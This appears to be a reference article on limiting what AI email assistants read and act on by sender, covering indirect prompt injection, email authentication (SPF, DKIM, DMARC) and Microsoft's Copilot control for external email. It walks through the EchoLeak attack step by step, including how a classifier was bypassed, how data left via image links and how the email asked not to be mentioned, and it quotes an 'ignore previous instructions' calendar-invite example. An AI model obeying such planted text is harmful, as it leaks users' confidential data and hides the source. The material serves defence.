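# Limiting what AI email assistants read and act on by who sent the message

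## Why would an email assistant need to check who sent a message?

An inbox assistant is an AI system that reads a user's email and may also draft, send, file or delete messages. Examples include Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their mail and their organisation's files, and a general-purpose AI agent connected to a Gmail account. Anyone who knows an email address can write to it, so these assistants read a great deal of text by strangers, some of whom write text meant to take control of the assistant. One proposed defence is a sender gate, a rule that limits which messages the assistant may read or act on according to who sent them. A strict gate might admit only messages from people the user has already written to, or only those from the user's own organisation.

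*Agentic Email* (2026), an essay on Martin Fowler's website, describes people who already let agents read all their mail, decide which messages to ignore, answer some of them unprompted, and accept or decline meetings. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a 2026 report by the investor Menlo in which 36% of consumers have given agents access to their email, though it is unclear from the quoted line whether that means all consumers or only those who use agents. Access to a mailbox can also give access to other accounts, because many services send password-reset links by email. An assistant that can forward and delete messages could send those links to an attacker and then delete the evidence.

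### How a message becomes an instruction

Email assistants run on large language models, which continue the text they are given, called the context. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) hijacked all 63 email-agent applications they studied. They divide an email agent's context into four parts: the developer's standing instructions, the user's current request, the mail the agent has retrieved so far, and the tools it may use, such as search, send and delete. An outsider who knows only the victim's address can write to the mail part, and the model chooses its next action based on all four.

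Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarize today's unread messages and draft a reply to each, an example from *AttriGuard* (2026). The assistant fetches every recent message and copies the text into its context. If one message contains a line asking for the user's passport number to be sent to an outside address, that line is now in the same context as the user's request, and the model may carry it out. This is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker never talks to the AI system, but puts text in content it reads so that the system will follow the text as an instruction. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the underlying fault as a mismatch of authority, in which an outside source with no right to direct the system ends up directing it.

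Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers learned to send commands and user input to the database separately, so that the input could never run as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that language models can't be fixed this way because they have no separate channels for instructions and data. A model only predicts the next token (a small piece of text) from all the text before it. He thinks it very possible that developers will never fully stop prompt injection.

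Developers can make a model less likely to follow instructions hidden in an email by training it to rank the user's instructions above retrieved text, marking that text as data, and running classifiers that look for injected commands. These measures don't create a firm boundary between instructions and data, and *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) likewise traces the weakness to the probabilistic way models read their context. Detection can also come too late. Researchers at Salt Labs emailed hidden instructions to a Gmail account connected to the Manus agent, which flagged them as malicious. But according to TechRadar, the researchers concluded that Manus had already started to follow the instructions when a security mechanism interrupted it. They then disguised a harmless piece of code in an obscure encoding, and Manus ran it before warning the user.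 That specific vulnerability has since been fixed.

If the wording of a message isn't enough to tell whether the model will obey it, it helps to check something else, most obviously the sender. Ordinary software can look up where a message came from before the model reads any of it, and the wording of the body can't change the result.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal an organisation's data by sending one employee one email. Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, discovered it. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the flaw was reported to Microsoft in January 2025, fixed on Microsoft's servers in May, and publicly disclosed as CVE-2025-32711 on June 11. The steps below follow the researchers' own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*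 (Ravia, 2025).

The attack began with an email that read like office correspondence. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions, but the researchers got past it by addressing their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning Copilot or AI. The attack worked "without any restriction on the sender's email". Once the message was in the mailbox, the employee did not have to open it.

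Next, the employee asked Copilot a question. Before answering, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats, and adds passages that look relevant to its context, a step called grounding. The researchers had written a long email with sections on topics such as staff onboarding, human-resources questions and leave of absence, and had repeated their instructions under each heading so that many everyday questions would retrieve part of it. Once Copilot retrieved part of the email, a stranger's text was in the same context as the company's confidential documents.

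The instructions had Copilot pick out the most sensitive item it could see and append it to a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot normally strips outside links from its answers, but the filter missed one way of formatting them. Someone would still have to click a link, so the researchers had Copilot present the address as an image, which a browser fetches as soon as the answer appears. The browser would load images only from an approved list of domains, but a Microsoft Teams service on that list would fetch other addresses on request, and it passed the stolen item to the attacker. The email also contained a request never to mention it, so Copilot's answer didn't show where the attack had come from.

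The attack, which Aim called "zero-click", still requires the victim to use the assistant, though only in the normal way. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* pointed out that in the company's demonstration video, the victim asks Copilot about a subject that the hostile email covers. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists a severity of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US standards institute NIST. Microsoft, unlike NIST, counted the damage as spreading beyond the flawed component. The record shows no known use of the flaw by real attackers.

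A sender gate would have broken the attack chain at the grounding step. If Copilot had left mail from unknown outsiders out of its search, it would not have retrieved the attacker's email, and the link and image tricks would have had no data to send out. Reddy and Gujral also conclude that the attack fails by design if the assistant never uses mail from unknown external senders to answer questions about internal projects. They worked from published accounts and did not reproduce the attack, so this conclusion rests on reasoning rather than a test. But their table of defences also marks an internal-only default as failing against the final leak. Perhaps the two statements are compatible because the gate blocks the attacker's email without blocking the leak itself, so a hostile instruction that arrived by another route, such as a shared document, could still have sent data out through the image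 trick.

It is less clear whether customers could have turned on such a gate at the time. Ravia wrote that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. However, *EchoLeak*, Aim Labs' question-and-answer page, mentions a setting that keeps Copilot away from external email. Microsoft may have added that setting with its patches.

Microsoft has repeatedly had to block new ways of getting data out of Copilot. On December 3, 2026, the same research team, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more attacks on Copilot under the name ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the attacks got data out through Bing's fetching of images, documents that Copilot generated and Microsoft's background systems then processed, and the supposedly isolated environment where Copilot runs code.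 Microsoft patched all three between September and November. Cato, a security vendor, complains that Microsoft has made too little progress. It is hard to dispute that some of Copilot's new features gave attackers new ways to get data out, and that each attack still started with an email from the attacker that Copilot processed during a normal request.

### Three questions about a sender

The rule "only read mail from people I trust" combines three questions, and a check that skips one of them fails in a predictable way.

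1. **Who does the message claim to be from?** The reader sees a From address. The sending side writes that address and can forge it, much as anyone can write any return address on an envelope.
2. **Is the claim verified?** The receiving mail system can check whether the domain in the From address, the part after the @ sign, vouches for the message. A successful check says something about the domain. It does not identify the person at the keyboard.
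3. **Is that sender trusted?** This is a choice by the user or the organisation. They might trust known contacts (people in the address book or with whom the user has corresponded), internal domains that belong to the organisation, or an allowlist, meaning an explicit list of approved addresses and domains.

Verifying who sent a message is different from deciding whether to trust them. A fraudster can register a new domain, set it up properly and send mail that passes every check, because the mail does come from that domain. A user may also trust a colleague and still receive a message in that colleague's name that someone else wrote.

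The From address can mislead software as well as people. In October 2026 the security company Barracuda described a phishing email with hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, the message looked like internal correspondence and had the same address in its From and To fields. A sender check that accepted any message showing the user's own address would have let it through.

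One invented inbox will serve for the rest of this reference. Ruth Okell manages the office of a small company that builds staircases. Her assistant summarises her mail each morning, answers questions from her messages and the company's files, and can send replies. Five messages arrive overnight:

- **Message A** is the monthly production report from her colleague Colin, sent from his company account.
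- **Message B** is an invoice from Benbow Timber, which has supplied the company with oak for years.
- **Message C** is a first enquiry from an architect who wants a price for four staircases and has never written before.
- **Message D** shows Colin's name and company address, but a stranger sent it. Hidden text in it asks the assistant to collect the company's price lists and forward them.
- **Message E** comes from Benbow Timber's real mailbox, which an attacker now controls. It gives new bank details for future payments, and hidden text asks the assistant to list the change as an urgent task.

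Colin's report and the Benbow invoice pass on all three questions. The architect's enquiry names its true sender, and the architect's domain may well verify that, but Ruth has no history with this person, so a gate that admits only trusted senders rejects a paying customer. The forged message from "Colin" gets in if the gate compares the From address with Ruth's contacts without verifying it. The hostile message from Benbow passes on all three questions, just as the honest invoice does, because the address is genuine, the domain verifies it and Ruth trusts the supplier.

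### Reading and acting

A sender gate can either keep a message out of the model's context or let the model read it but limit what the assistant may do afterwards.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives an example of limiting what an assistant reads by who sent it. Meta advises that, within one session, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. For an imagined "Email-Bot" that needs access to the private mailbox and the ability to send mail, Meta suggests processing only messages from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. Meta also offers a design in which the bot reads everything but sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. This second design limits the bot's actions based on where the outgoing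 mail goes, regardless of who sent the incoming message.

David C passes on a rule for limiting an assistant's actions according to who sent the message, taken from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's level. A company would not let a random correspondent operate its payment system, so an assistant should not be able to operate it while reading that person's email.

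If the assistant limits whose messages it reads, Ruth's morning summary leaves out the architect's enquiry, and she finds it only if she looks through the inbox herself. If it limits only whose messages it acts on, the summary includes the enquiry and the assistant waits for her before doing anything about it. However, any hostile text from strangers then enters the assistant's context too, where it can at least distort the summary.

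Limits on an assistant's actions also depend on what counts as an action. In EchoLeak, data leaked when Copilot answered an employee's question and the employee's browser loaded a picture. A rule that covered only sending, deleting and paying would not have prevented the leak.

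## What do SPF, DKIM and DMARC prove about a sender?

A sender gate depends on knowing where a message came from, and the From address alone doesn't prove that. Mail systems therefore run three checks, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, to find out whether the owner of a domain authorised a message that uses its name. Engineers developed these checks to fight spam and phishing, years before people connected AI assistants to their inboxes.

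In May 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards as numbered documents called RFCs, replaced its 2015 DMARC specification, RFC 7489. The old specification was only informational. According to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026), the new one is on the IETF's Standards Track and has three parts, with RFC 9989 covering the core protocol and two more covering the reports that receiving systems send to domain owners. The revision changed some details of how DMARC works, but a pass still means what it meant before.

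### What each check compares

When a server sends a message, it first gives the receiving server an envelope sender, the address to which delivery failures should go. It then transmits the message, including the From address that the reader will see. The two addresses can differ, and a dishonest sender can write anything in either. Kitterman (2014), in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*, points out that mail protocols do not restrict what a sending server gives as the envelope sender.

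**SPF** checks whether the connecting server is allowed to send mail for the domain in the envelope sender. The domain's owner publishes a list of permitted servers in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory of domain names. The receiving server looks up that list and checks whether the connecting server's network address is on it. SPF doesn't check the From address.

With **DKIM**, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature covering the body and a chosen set of headers, which must include the From header, along with the name of the signing domain. The receiving server fetches that domain's public key from the DNS and checks the signature. If it is valid, someone with the domain's private key signed the message, and nobody has altered the signed parts since. But the signing domain may be unrelated to the From address. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*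 (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) separates the signer from the supposed author, since the signer might be the author's organisation, a relay that handled the message, or an agent of either.

**DMARC** connects these results to the address that the reader sees. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the text of RFC 9989, set out the procedure:

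1. Take the domain from the From address.
2. Look in the DNS for a DMARC record that covers this domain. If there is none, stop.
3. Collect the domains that passed SPF or DKIM for this message.
4. If at least one of them matches the From domain, the message passes. If none does, it fails.

The match in step 4 is called alignment. One aligned result is enough to pass DMARC, so a message that fails SPF can still pass through its DKIM signature.

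### Two messages from "Colin"

Ruth's inbox contains a real message from her colleague Colin and a forged one. Suppose the staircase company owns the domain stairs.example, and Colin's production report, message A, travels over the internet from one of the company's own servers. In simplified form, the receiving server sees this:

```
Connecting server:  192.0.2.10
Envelope sender:    colin@stairs.example
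From:               Colin <colin@stairs.example>
DKIM-Signature:     d=stairs.example
```

The company's SPF list includes 192.0.2.10, so SPF passes for stairs.example. The signature matches the company's public key, so DKIM passes for stairs.example too. Both domains match the From domain, so the message passes DMARC.

Message D, the forgery, comes from a stranger who owns the domain postroom.example:

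```
Connecting server:  203.0.113.77
Envelope sender:    offers@postroom.example
From:               Colin <colin@stairs.example>
DKIM-Signature:     d=postroom.example
```

The stranger has set up postroom.example properly. Its SPF list includes the connecting server, so SPF passes. Its key matches the signature, so DKIM passes too. DMARC fails because both passes are for postroom.example, while the From address uses stairs.example.

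A developer who checked only for "SPF pass" or "DKIM pass" would let the forgery through, because anyone who owns a domain, including a criminal, can publish an SPF list for it or sign mail with its key. Neither result verifies the From address until software compares its domain with the one that passed, so Herr and Levine require the two to align.

### Relaxed and strict alignment

Large senders often use several subdomains. Colin's report might come from an automated system whose envelope sender is at reports.stairs.example while the From address stays at stairs.example. The company can choose between two kinds of alignment in its DMARC record:

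- Under **relaxed alignment**, the two domains match if they belong to the same organisational domain. Both belong to stairs.example here, so the report passes.
- Under **strict alignment**, the two domains must be identical. The report would need a DKIM signature from stairs.example itself to pass.

Relaxed alignment is the default, and Herr and Levine write that nearly all domain owners have found it sufficient. But it lets whoever controls a subdomain's mail settings send mail that passes as the main domain, so a company has to be careful about giving others control of subdomains.

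The receiving server also has to work out where an organisation's domain begins. Names ending in stairs.example have the same owner, but those ending in .com usually don't. Receivers used to consult the Public Suffix List, a shared file of endings, such as .com and .co.uk, under which unrelated people can register names. The 2026 standard replaces it with a "DNS Tree Walk", in which the receiver looks for DMARC records at the full name and then at progressively shorter ones. A mistake at this step can make two unrelated domains appear aligned.

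### What happens to mail that fails

The DMARC record also contains the owner's preference for handling mail that fails:

- **None** expresses no preference. Owners often start here, collecting reports on who sends mail under their name before they choose a stricter policy.
- **Quarantine** marks failing mail as suspicious. Mail providers commonly put such messages in the spam folder.
- **Reject** means the owner regards every failure as an invalid use of the domain.

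The receiving system makes the final decision. The 2026 standard forbids receivers from rejecting a message solely because the domain's policy is reject. Without other evidence about the message, they must treat it as if the policy were quarantine. Herr and Levine admit that few receivers are this careful in practice.

So message D may well reach Ruth's mailbox. If the company's DMARC policy is "none", it gives her mail provider no reason to hold back the forgery. Under a stricter policy, the message may go to her spam folder, where an assistant that searches every folder could still find it.

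But a gate doesn't have to rely on the provider's filtering. A domain's DMARC policy only covers how receivers should handle mail that fails, and mail from a domain whose policy is "none" can still pass. If Ruth's assistant requires a DMARC pass before it treats a message as Colin's, the forgery fails that test even if the provider delivers it. A developer who assumes that the provider has removed all forged mail is relying on the policies of thousands of other organisations.

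Most of those organisations probably don't have a strict DMARC policy. DMARCguard's *ARC Email Authentication* reports that 12.8% of the 5,499,028 domains the company scanned through 2026, about 702,000, had a policy of quarantine or reject. DMARCguard sells DMARC services. The figure also counts domains, not messages, so a dormant website's domain counts as much as a bank's. Mail from domains with strict policies could still make up a large share of a typical inbox.

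In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, with the From domain aligned with the SPF or DKIM domain. Google applied this to anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Microsoft introduced similar rules for its consumer Outlook addresses in May 2025, also with a threshold of 5,000 a day. These rules help a gate recognise newsletters and shop receipts, but all three providers accepted a DMARC policy of none, so the rules don't oblige those senders to ask for strict handling of forgeries. The rules also don't cover small senders. Benbow Timber and the architect probably send a few dozen messages a day, and either could have no DMARC record.

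### Why honest mail fails

A DMARC failure doesn't prove that a message is forged. Forwarding, mailing lists and outside mail services can all make honest mail fail.

Suppose Benbow Timber sends its invoice to an old address of Ruth's at a trade association, which automatically forwards it to her company mailbox. The company's server receives the message from the association's server, which isn't on Benbow's SPF list, so SPF fails. Some forwarders avoid that failure by substituting their own address as the envelope sender. SPF then passes for the association's domain, but that domain doesn't align with Benbow's From address, so the pass doesn't count toward DMARC.

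Benbow's DKIM signature usually survives forwarding because it travels with the message. The forwarded invoice therefore still passes DMARC if Benbow signs its mail, but fails if Benbow relies on SPF alone. For this reason, Herr and Levine require any domain with a reject policy to sign its messages as well. Some receiving servers check SPF before they accept the text of a message. If the domain's SPF list tells receivers to refuse mail from any server not on it, they may reject a signed message before they see the signature.

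Mailing lists cause more trouble because they often alter messages. A list might add its name to the subject line and an unsubscribe notice at the bottom. Either change can break the author's DKIM signature, and SPF no longer aligns because the list's server is sending the message. If the author's domain has a reject policy, subscribers' mail systems may refuse the post. The list software can then treat the refusals as a sign that the addresses are dead and unsubscribe those people. Herr and Levine therefore advise against a reject policy for domains whose users might post to mailing lists.

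List operators have worked around the problem by changing the From address. Some replace it with the list's address. Others build a new address from the author's, so that bob@example.com becomes something like bob=example.com@user.somelist.example. The post then passes DMARC for the list's domain rather than the author's.

This workaround creates a problem for a gate based on known contacts. If Colin posts to the joiners' list, Ruth's copy may no longer show the address she has saved for him, so the gate treats him as an unknown sender. Ruth could put the list's domain on her allowlist, but the gate would then let through messages from everyone who can post there.

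Outside services can break alignment without any forwarding. Benbow might use an online accounting service that puts Benbow's address in the From field but sends from its own servers and signs with its own domain. Genuine invoices then fail DMARC until Benbow arranges an aligned signature or envelope sender. Receivers send domain owners reports that help them find such problems, though Herr and Levine warn that an organisation may need many months of reports to be sure that all its mail passes.

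### ARC and DKIM2

In 2019 the IETF published the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), an experimental fix for forwarded mail that fails these checks. A forwarder that uses ARC records the message's SPF, DKIM and DMARC results on arrival, then signs that record together with the message. The next handler can add its own signed record, forming a chain. When Benbow's invoice reaches Ruth's server and fails DMARC, the server can check the chain and find that the invoice passed when the trade association first received it.

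This works only if the receiver trusts the forwarder. A dishonest forwarder can record a pass for a message it invented, and its signature on that record will still be valid. Ruth's mail system would therefore need a list of trustworthy forwarders, much as a gate needs a list of trustworthy senders.

*Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026), an April draft for the IETF's DMARC working group, proposes ending the ARC experiment and recommends that senders and receivers without an existing relationship stop relying on ARC. Seth (2026) objected to the timing on the group's mailing list, reporting evidence of strong adoption and arguing that ARC should keep its status until a replacement such as DKIM2 is ready. But Herr and Levine count ARC among several repairs that have not become widely used. Both accounts could be right if many large providers add ARC records but few receivers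 base decisions on them. Either way, an assistant's developer has little reason to accept an ARC record from an unfamiliar forwarder as proof of the original sender.

DKIM2, the proposed replacement for DKIM, would have each domain that handles a message add a signature. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) describes a signature that covers a hash (a short fingerprint) of the message's current contents and details of its transmission. *DKIM2* (Gondwana, Clayton and Chuang, 2025), subtitled "signing the source and destination of every email", bases its case for the change partly on lessons from ARC. A receiver could then trace a message's route and, according to PowerDMARC's *DKIM2 Explained* (2026), see changes made along the way. That could let the joiners' list add its footer without hiding that Colin's domain sent the original.

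A gate cannot use DKIM2 yet. The core specification was still a working-group draft when it reached its ninth numbered revision on 1 November 2026. *DKIM2 Best Practices* (Herr, 2026), a companion guide, first appeared as a draft in June. PowerDMARC, which sells email authentication services, wrote in August that mailbox providers had not deployed DKIM2 and that its design could still change materially.

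### How an assistant can obtain the result

An assistant doesn't need to repeat these checks, and usually it can't. SPF requires the network address of the connecting server, which the receiving server observes directly during delivery. That server can record the results in a header called Authentication-Results, which Kucherawy (2019), in *Message Header Field for Indicating Message Authentication Status*, RFC 8601, designed for programs to read. For message A, Ruth's server would add:

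```
Authentication-Results: mx.stairs.example;
  spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=stairs.example;
  dkim=pass header.d=stairs.example;
  dmarc=pass header.from=stairs.example
```

For message D it would add:

```
Authentication-Results: mx.stairs.example;
  spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=postroom.example;
  dkim=pass header.d=postroom.example;
  dmarc=fail header.from=stairs.example
```

The first line names the system that performed the checks, here the company's receiving server, mx.stairs.example. Each later line gives a result and the domain it applies to, so software can easily find the mismatch in message D.

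However, the header is ordinary text, so the stranger could add one to message D before sending it, naming mx.stairs.example and claiming a DMARC pass. Kucherawy therefore requires the receiving server to delete any such header from outside that uses the server's own name, and then add its real one. If the server doesn't do this, the assistant may find two headers that name the same server but give opposite results.

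Software should trust only the header added by the user's own mail system. A company may rent that system from a provider such as Google or Microsoft, and Kucherawy treats rented servers as part of the organisation's trusted area if they handle its mail under its authority. Software should ignore the header until an administrator has told it which server name to accept and has confirmed that the server removes forged copies. It should also ignore copies inside attached messages, such as an old email forwarded as an attachment, because those results come from an earlier delivery and may be forged.

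Genuine internal messages may lack the header. A message from Colin to Ruth might never leave the company's mail system, so the server that checks incoming internet mail may never process it. The mail system has to add the header to internal messages or mark them in some other trustworthy way. Otherwise, a gate that requires a pass would block messages from colleagues.

A DMARC check can also end without a pass or a failure. Herr and Levine define five results:

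| Result | When it occurs | What a gate can infer |
|---|---|---|
| pass | The From domain has a DMARC record, and an aligned domain passed SPF or DKIM | The domain authorised the message |
| fail | The domain has a record, but no aligned domain passed | The message may be forged, or honest mail may have broken on the way |
| none | The domain has no DMARC record | Nothing about whether the address is genuine |
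| temperror | A temporary fault, such as an unreachable DNS server, stopped the check | Nothing yet, though a later attempt may succeed |
| permerror | A lasting fault, such as a badly written record, stopped the check | Nothing, and another attempt will probably end the same way |

The DMARC result "none" means that the domain has no DMARC record. It is unrelated to the policy "none", since a domain with that policy does have a record and can pass. A developer who blocks only messages marked "fail" would admit forged mail that claims to come from any domain without a record. It is safer to treat a sender as authenticated only when the result is "pass".

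Put together, the code for a gate could work like this:

1. Find the Authentication-Results header that names the user's own mail system.
2. Read the DMARC result, and treat the sender as unauthenticated unless it is "pass".
3. Confirm that the message has a single From address and that its domain is the one in the result.
4. Look up the full address in the user's contacts, internal domains or allowlist.
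5. Pass the message to the assistant, withhold it or limit the assistant's actions, according to the outcome.

These steps should run in ordinary software before the message reaches the language model. If a developer instead gave the model all the headers and told it to trust only authenticated senders, the model would read the real result in the same context as the attacker's text. The stranger could put a fake header in the body of message D, or a sentence claiming that the company's IT department has verified the message, and the model might treat the message as authenticated. As David C argued about prompt injection in general, a language model has no separate channel that would keep the real result apart from the attacker's text.

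Code reads the authentication result from a fixed place and compares names exactly. Kucherawy gives the example of examp1e.com, in which the digit 1 replaces the letter l. A person or a model might miss the difference, but a program that compares the name with an allowlist won't.

The connection between a mailbox and an assistant may pass along only the sender's name, the subject and the body, in which case the assistant's developer can't apply a DMARC check. The developer would need access to the headers, or the mail provider would have to supply the result in a separate field that senders can't write to. According to Kucherawy, an outsider would have no way to forge a result supplied in a separate field.

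### What a pass does not prove

A DMARC pass verifies the domain in the sender's address, but not the part before the @ sign or the display name (such as "Colin"), so it doesn't identify the person who wrote the message. Whether a message from colin@stairs.example came from Colin's account depends on the company's own mail system, which may or may not stop one employee from sending as another. Similarly, if one of Ruth's contacts uses a free webmail service such as Gmail, a pass shows that Gmail's domain authorised the message, and Ruth relies on Google to prevent other customers from using that contact's address.

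S/MIME can verify individual senders by letting each person sign messages with their own key, and some governments and other organisations use it widely. Herr and Levine explain that DMARC's designers considered S/MIME but left it out, partly because it needs a system for distributing everyone's keys. Few of the people who write to Ruth are likely to have an S/MIME key.

A pass also doesn't show that the domain's owner is honest, since a fraudster's own domain can pass too. Herr and Levine say that a pass carries no "explicit or implicit value assertion" about the message or the owner of the domain. Many organisations have published very broad SPF lists, so a server that the owner never meant to authorise may be able to send mail that passes. The working group discussed removing SPF from DMARC but did not reach agreement.

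The checks also don't test whether a message's content is safe. Message E, from Benbow's hijacked mailbox, passes because Benbow's server sends and signs it like any genuine invoice. Hidden instructions to an AI assistant don't change the result, because DMARC doesn't evaluate a message's meaning.

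## Which senders do today's assistants trust?

Email authentication can confirm that a message came from Benbow Timber's domain, but someone still has to decide whether Ruth's assistant should trust Benbow. A sender gate therefore needs a rule and data to compare the sender with. The rule can be to trust the organisation's own domains, people the user already knows, or entries on an explicit list.

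### Internal domains, known contacts and allowlists

Under an internal-domain rule, an assistant trusts mail from the user's own organisation. Software compares the domain in the sender's address with the domains that the organisation has registered with its mail system. An administrator already maintains those domains so that mail can be delivered, so the rule takes little extra work. But it is crude because it treats all outside senders alike. The assistant trusts Colin's report because he has a company address, but it treats Benbow, which has supplied the company for years, the same as an architect who wrote for the first time last night.

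A known-contact rule checks the sender against the user's address book and past correspondence. Ruth keeps this data current just by saving addresses and answering mail. The rule admits Colin and Benbow, and it would admit the architect once Ruth had replied. The developer has to decide what counts as correspondence. If one incoming message were enough, every stranger would become a known contact by their second email, so it's safer to count only people Ruth has written to. Even then, an outsider might trick her into replying.

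With an allowlist, Ruth or an administrator approves particular addresses or domains. This gives the most control but takes the most work. Approving Benbow's whole domain would let in mail from a new bookkeeper there, whom a rule based on Ruth's saved addresses would treat as a stranger. But approving a domain is a bad idea when the contact uses free webmail, because an entry for gmail.com would admit anyone with a Gmail account.

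| Rule | Data it consults | Who sets it | A: Colin's report | B: Benbow's invoice | C: architect's enquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal domain | The organisation's registered domains | Administrator | Admitted | Excluded | Excluded |
| Known contact | Address book and sent mail | User, mostly by writing to people | Admitted | Admitted | Excluded until Ruth replies |
| Allowlist | Approved addresses and domains | User or administrator | Admitted if listed | Admitted if listed | Excluded, unless someone expected the enquiry |

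All three rules exclude the architect, at least at first. They differ mainly in how they treat outsiders the company already does business with.

### Microsoft's control over external email

Microsoft has built an internal-domain rule for Microsoft 365 Copilot. *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026), a Microsoft notice to administrators, describes a setting that stops Copilot from referring to external emails, summarising them or using them to ground its answers. Companies mostly use data loss prevention (DLP), a feature of Microsoft's Purview compliance software, to keep confidential data from leaking, but this setting restricts which emails Copilot can use. It is off by default, so Copilot can read external emails unless the company turns it on.

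An administrator sets it up as follows:

1. Create a custom DLP policy in Purview and apply it to Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. The same policy can't also cover other places, such as ordinary mailboxes.
2. Choose which employees the policy covers.
3. Add a rule with the condition that an email came from outside the organisation, and the action of preventing Copilot from processing it.
4. Turn the policy on. According to Microsoft, a change can take up to four hours to reach Copilot.

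Administrators can run the policy in simulation mode before they enforce it. In a May roadmap entry, Microsoft (2026) extended the control beyond Copilot's own chat to agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, its tool for making custom assistants, and publish to Microsoft 365 Copilot.

If Ruth's company turned the control on, her morning summary would include Colin's report but not Benbow's invoice or the architect's enquiry. Those two messages would still arrive, and she could open them herself. She would also see a notice that company policy had excluded some content. Asböck's *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* shows such a notice in the preview version. Without the notice, Ruth might take a short summary to mean that nobody outside the company had written.

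Microsoft's rule for external email is stricter than a related DLP rule for confidential files and emails. The related rule lets an administrator stop Copilot from using the content of items with a particular sensitivity label, such as "Highly Confidential", but Copilot may still list those items among its sources. Under the external-email rule, Copilot neither uses the message's content nor cites it.

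The control also hides mail that arrived before the administrator turned it on. In a test described in Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email*, a message from Google about Google Payments stayed in the inbox, but Copilot could no longer find it. This helps security, because a hostile email can sit in a mailbox until an ordinary question retrieves it, as in EchoLeak, but it is also disruptive. If Ruth asked Copilot what Benbow charged for oak last year, it might answer from Benbow's old emails on Monday and be unable to on Tuesday, after the control is turned on. Microsoft advises administrators to tell their helpdesks about the control before they enable it.

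Copilot may still read older external email, because many organisations move old messages to archive mailboxes, which it can also search. When the same website, Office 365 IT Pros, tested archive mailboxes for *Can Microsoft 365 Copilot Access Archive Mailboxes?*, the external-email block didn't work. This was one informal test of a preview feature, and Microsoft may fix the problem before general release. Until then, administrators can't be sure that the block covers archived mail.

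### What counts as an external sender

The control checks whether the sender's domain is one of the organisation's accepted domains. It doesn't inspect the body of the email, so an attacker can't get past it by rewording a hidden instruction, which is how Aim's researchers got past Microsoft's classifier in EchoLeak.

The control's weak point is that a sender's domain can be forged. In its documentation for the control, Microsoft doesn't mention SPF, DKIM or DMARC, or say whether "sender" means the From address or the envelope sender. If the control checks only the From domain, it would treat message D, in which a stranger uses Colin's address, as internal mail. Microsoft's mail system may already have sent the message to the spam folder, or may apply an undocumented check. An administrator should test the control with a forged internal message before relying on it.

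The control also doesn't let an administrator mark some outside domains as trusted, so Ruth's company couldn't exempt Benbow. Microsoft's notice refers to "external or untrusted domains", which might suggest otherwise, but the documentation describes no list of exceptions, only a condition that treats every sender outside the accepted domains as external.

Even companies under common ownership can count as outsiders. Microsoft gives each customer organisation a separate environment called a tenant, and a corporate group may have several. Up to five tenants can join as a "multi-tenant organization" so their staff can work together more easily. The control still treats mail from the other tenants as external, which Office 365 IT Pros found surprising because the purpose of joining tenants is to establish trust.

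An administrator can reduce the disruption by applying the control to fewer people. Office 365 IT Pros suggests covering executives, because Copilot can read whatever the signed-in user can, so an attack on an executive could expose a great deal. The website proposes doing this with an administrative unit, a defined group of accounts within an organisation, but Microsoft states that DLP policies for Copilot don't support administrative units. The administrator would instead have to select the executives when choosing which users the policy covers, a step that Asböck describes. Ruth is a poor candidate for the control because much of her job is dealing with suppliers and customers.

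It is unclear whether the control covers calendar invitations. Microsoft says the DLP rule for sensitivity labels doesn't support them, but doesn't say whether the external-email rule does. An invitation can carry hostile text just as an email can. *Prompt Injection Defense*, an online guide to securing a personal AI agent, gives the example of a meeting whose title is a command for the agent to ignore its previous instructions and forward all the owner's emails. An administrator would need to check whether Copilot can still read an outsider's invitation after the policy takes effect.

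Microsoft overstates the control's effect when it writes that it ensures Copilot's answers draw only on trusted internal sources. The control covers email, and outsiders' text can reach Copilot in other ways. Copilot can search the web, which Microsoft restricts through a separate rule for prompts containing sensitive information such as a credit card number. Employees can also upload files with their prompts, and DLP doesn't scan those files' contents. If Ruth saved the architect's drawings and notes in OneDrive, the company's online file storage, Copilot could probably read them there, even though it couldn't read the email they came with.

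### The unfinished history of the control

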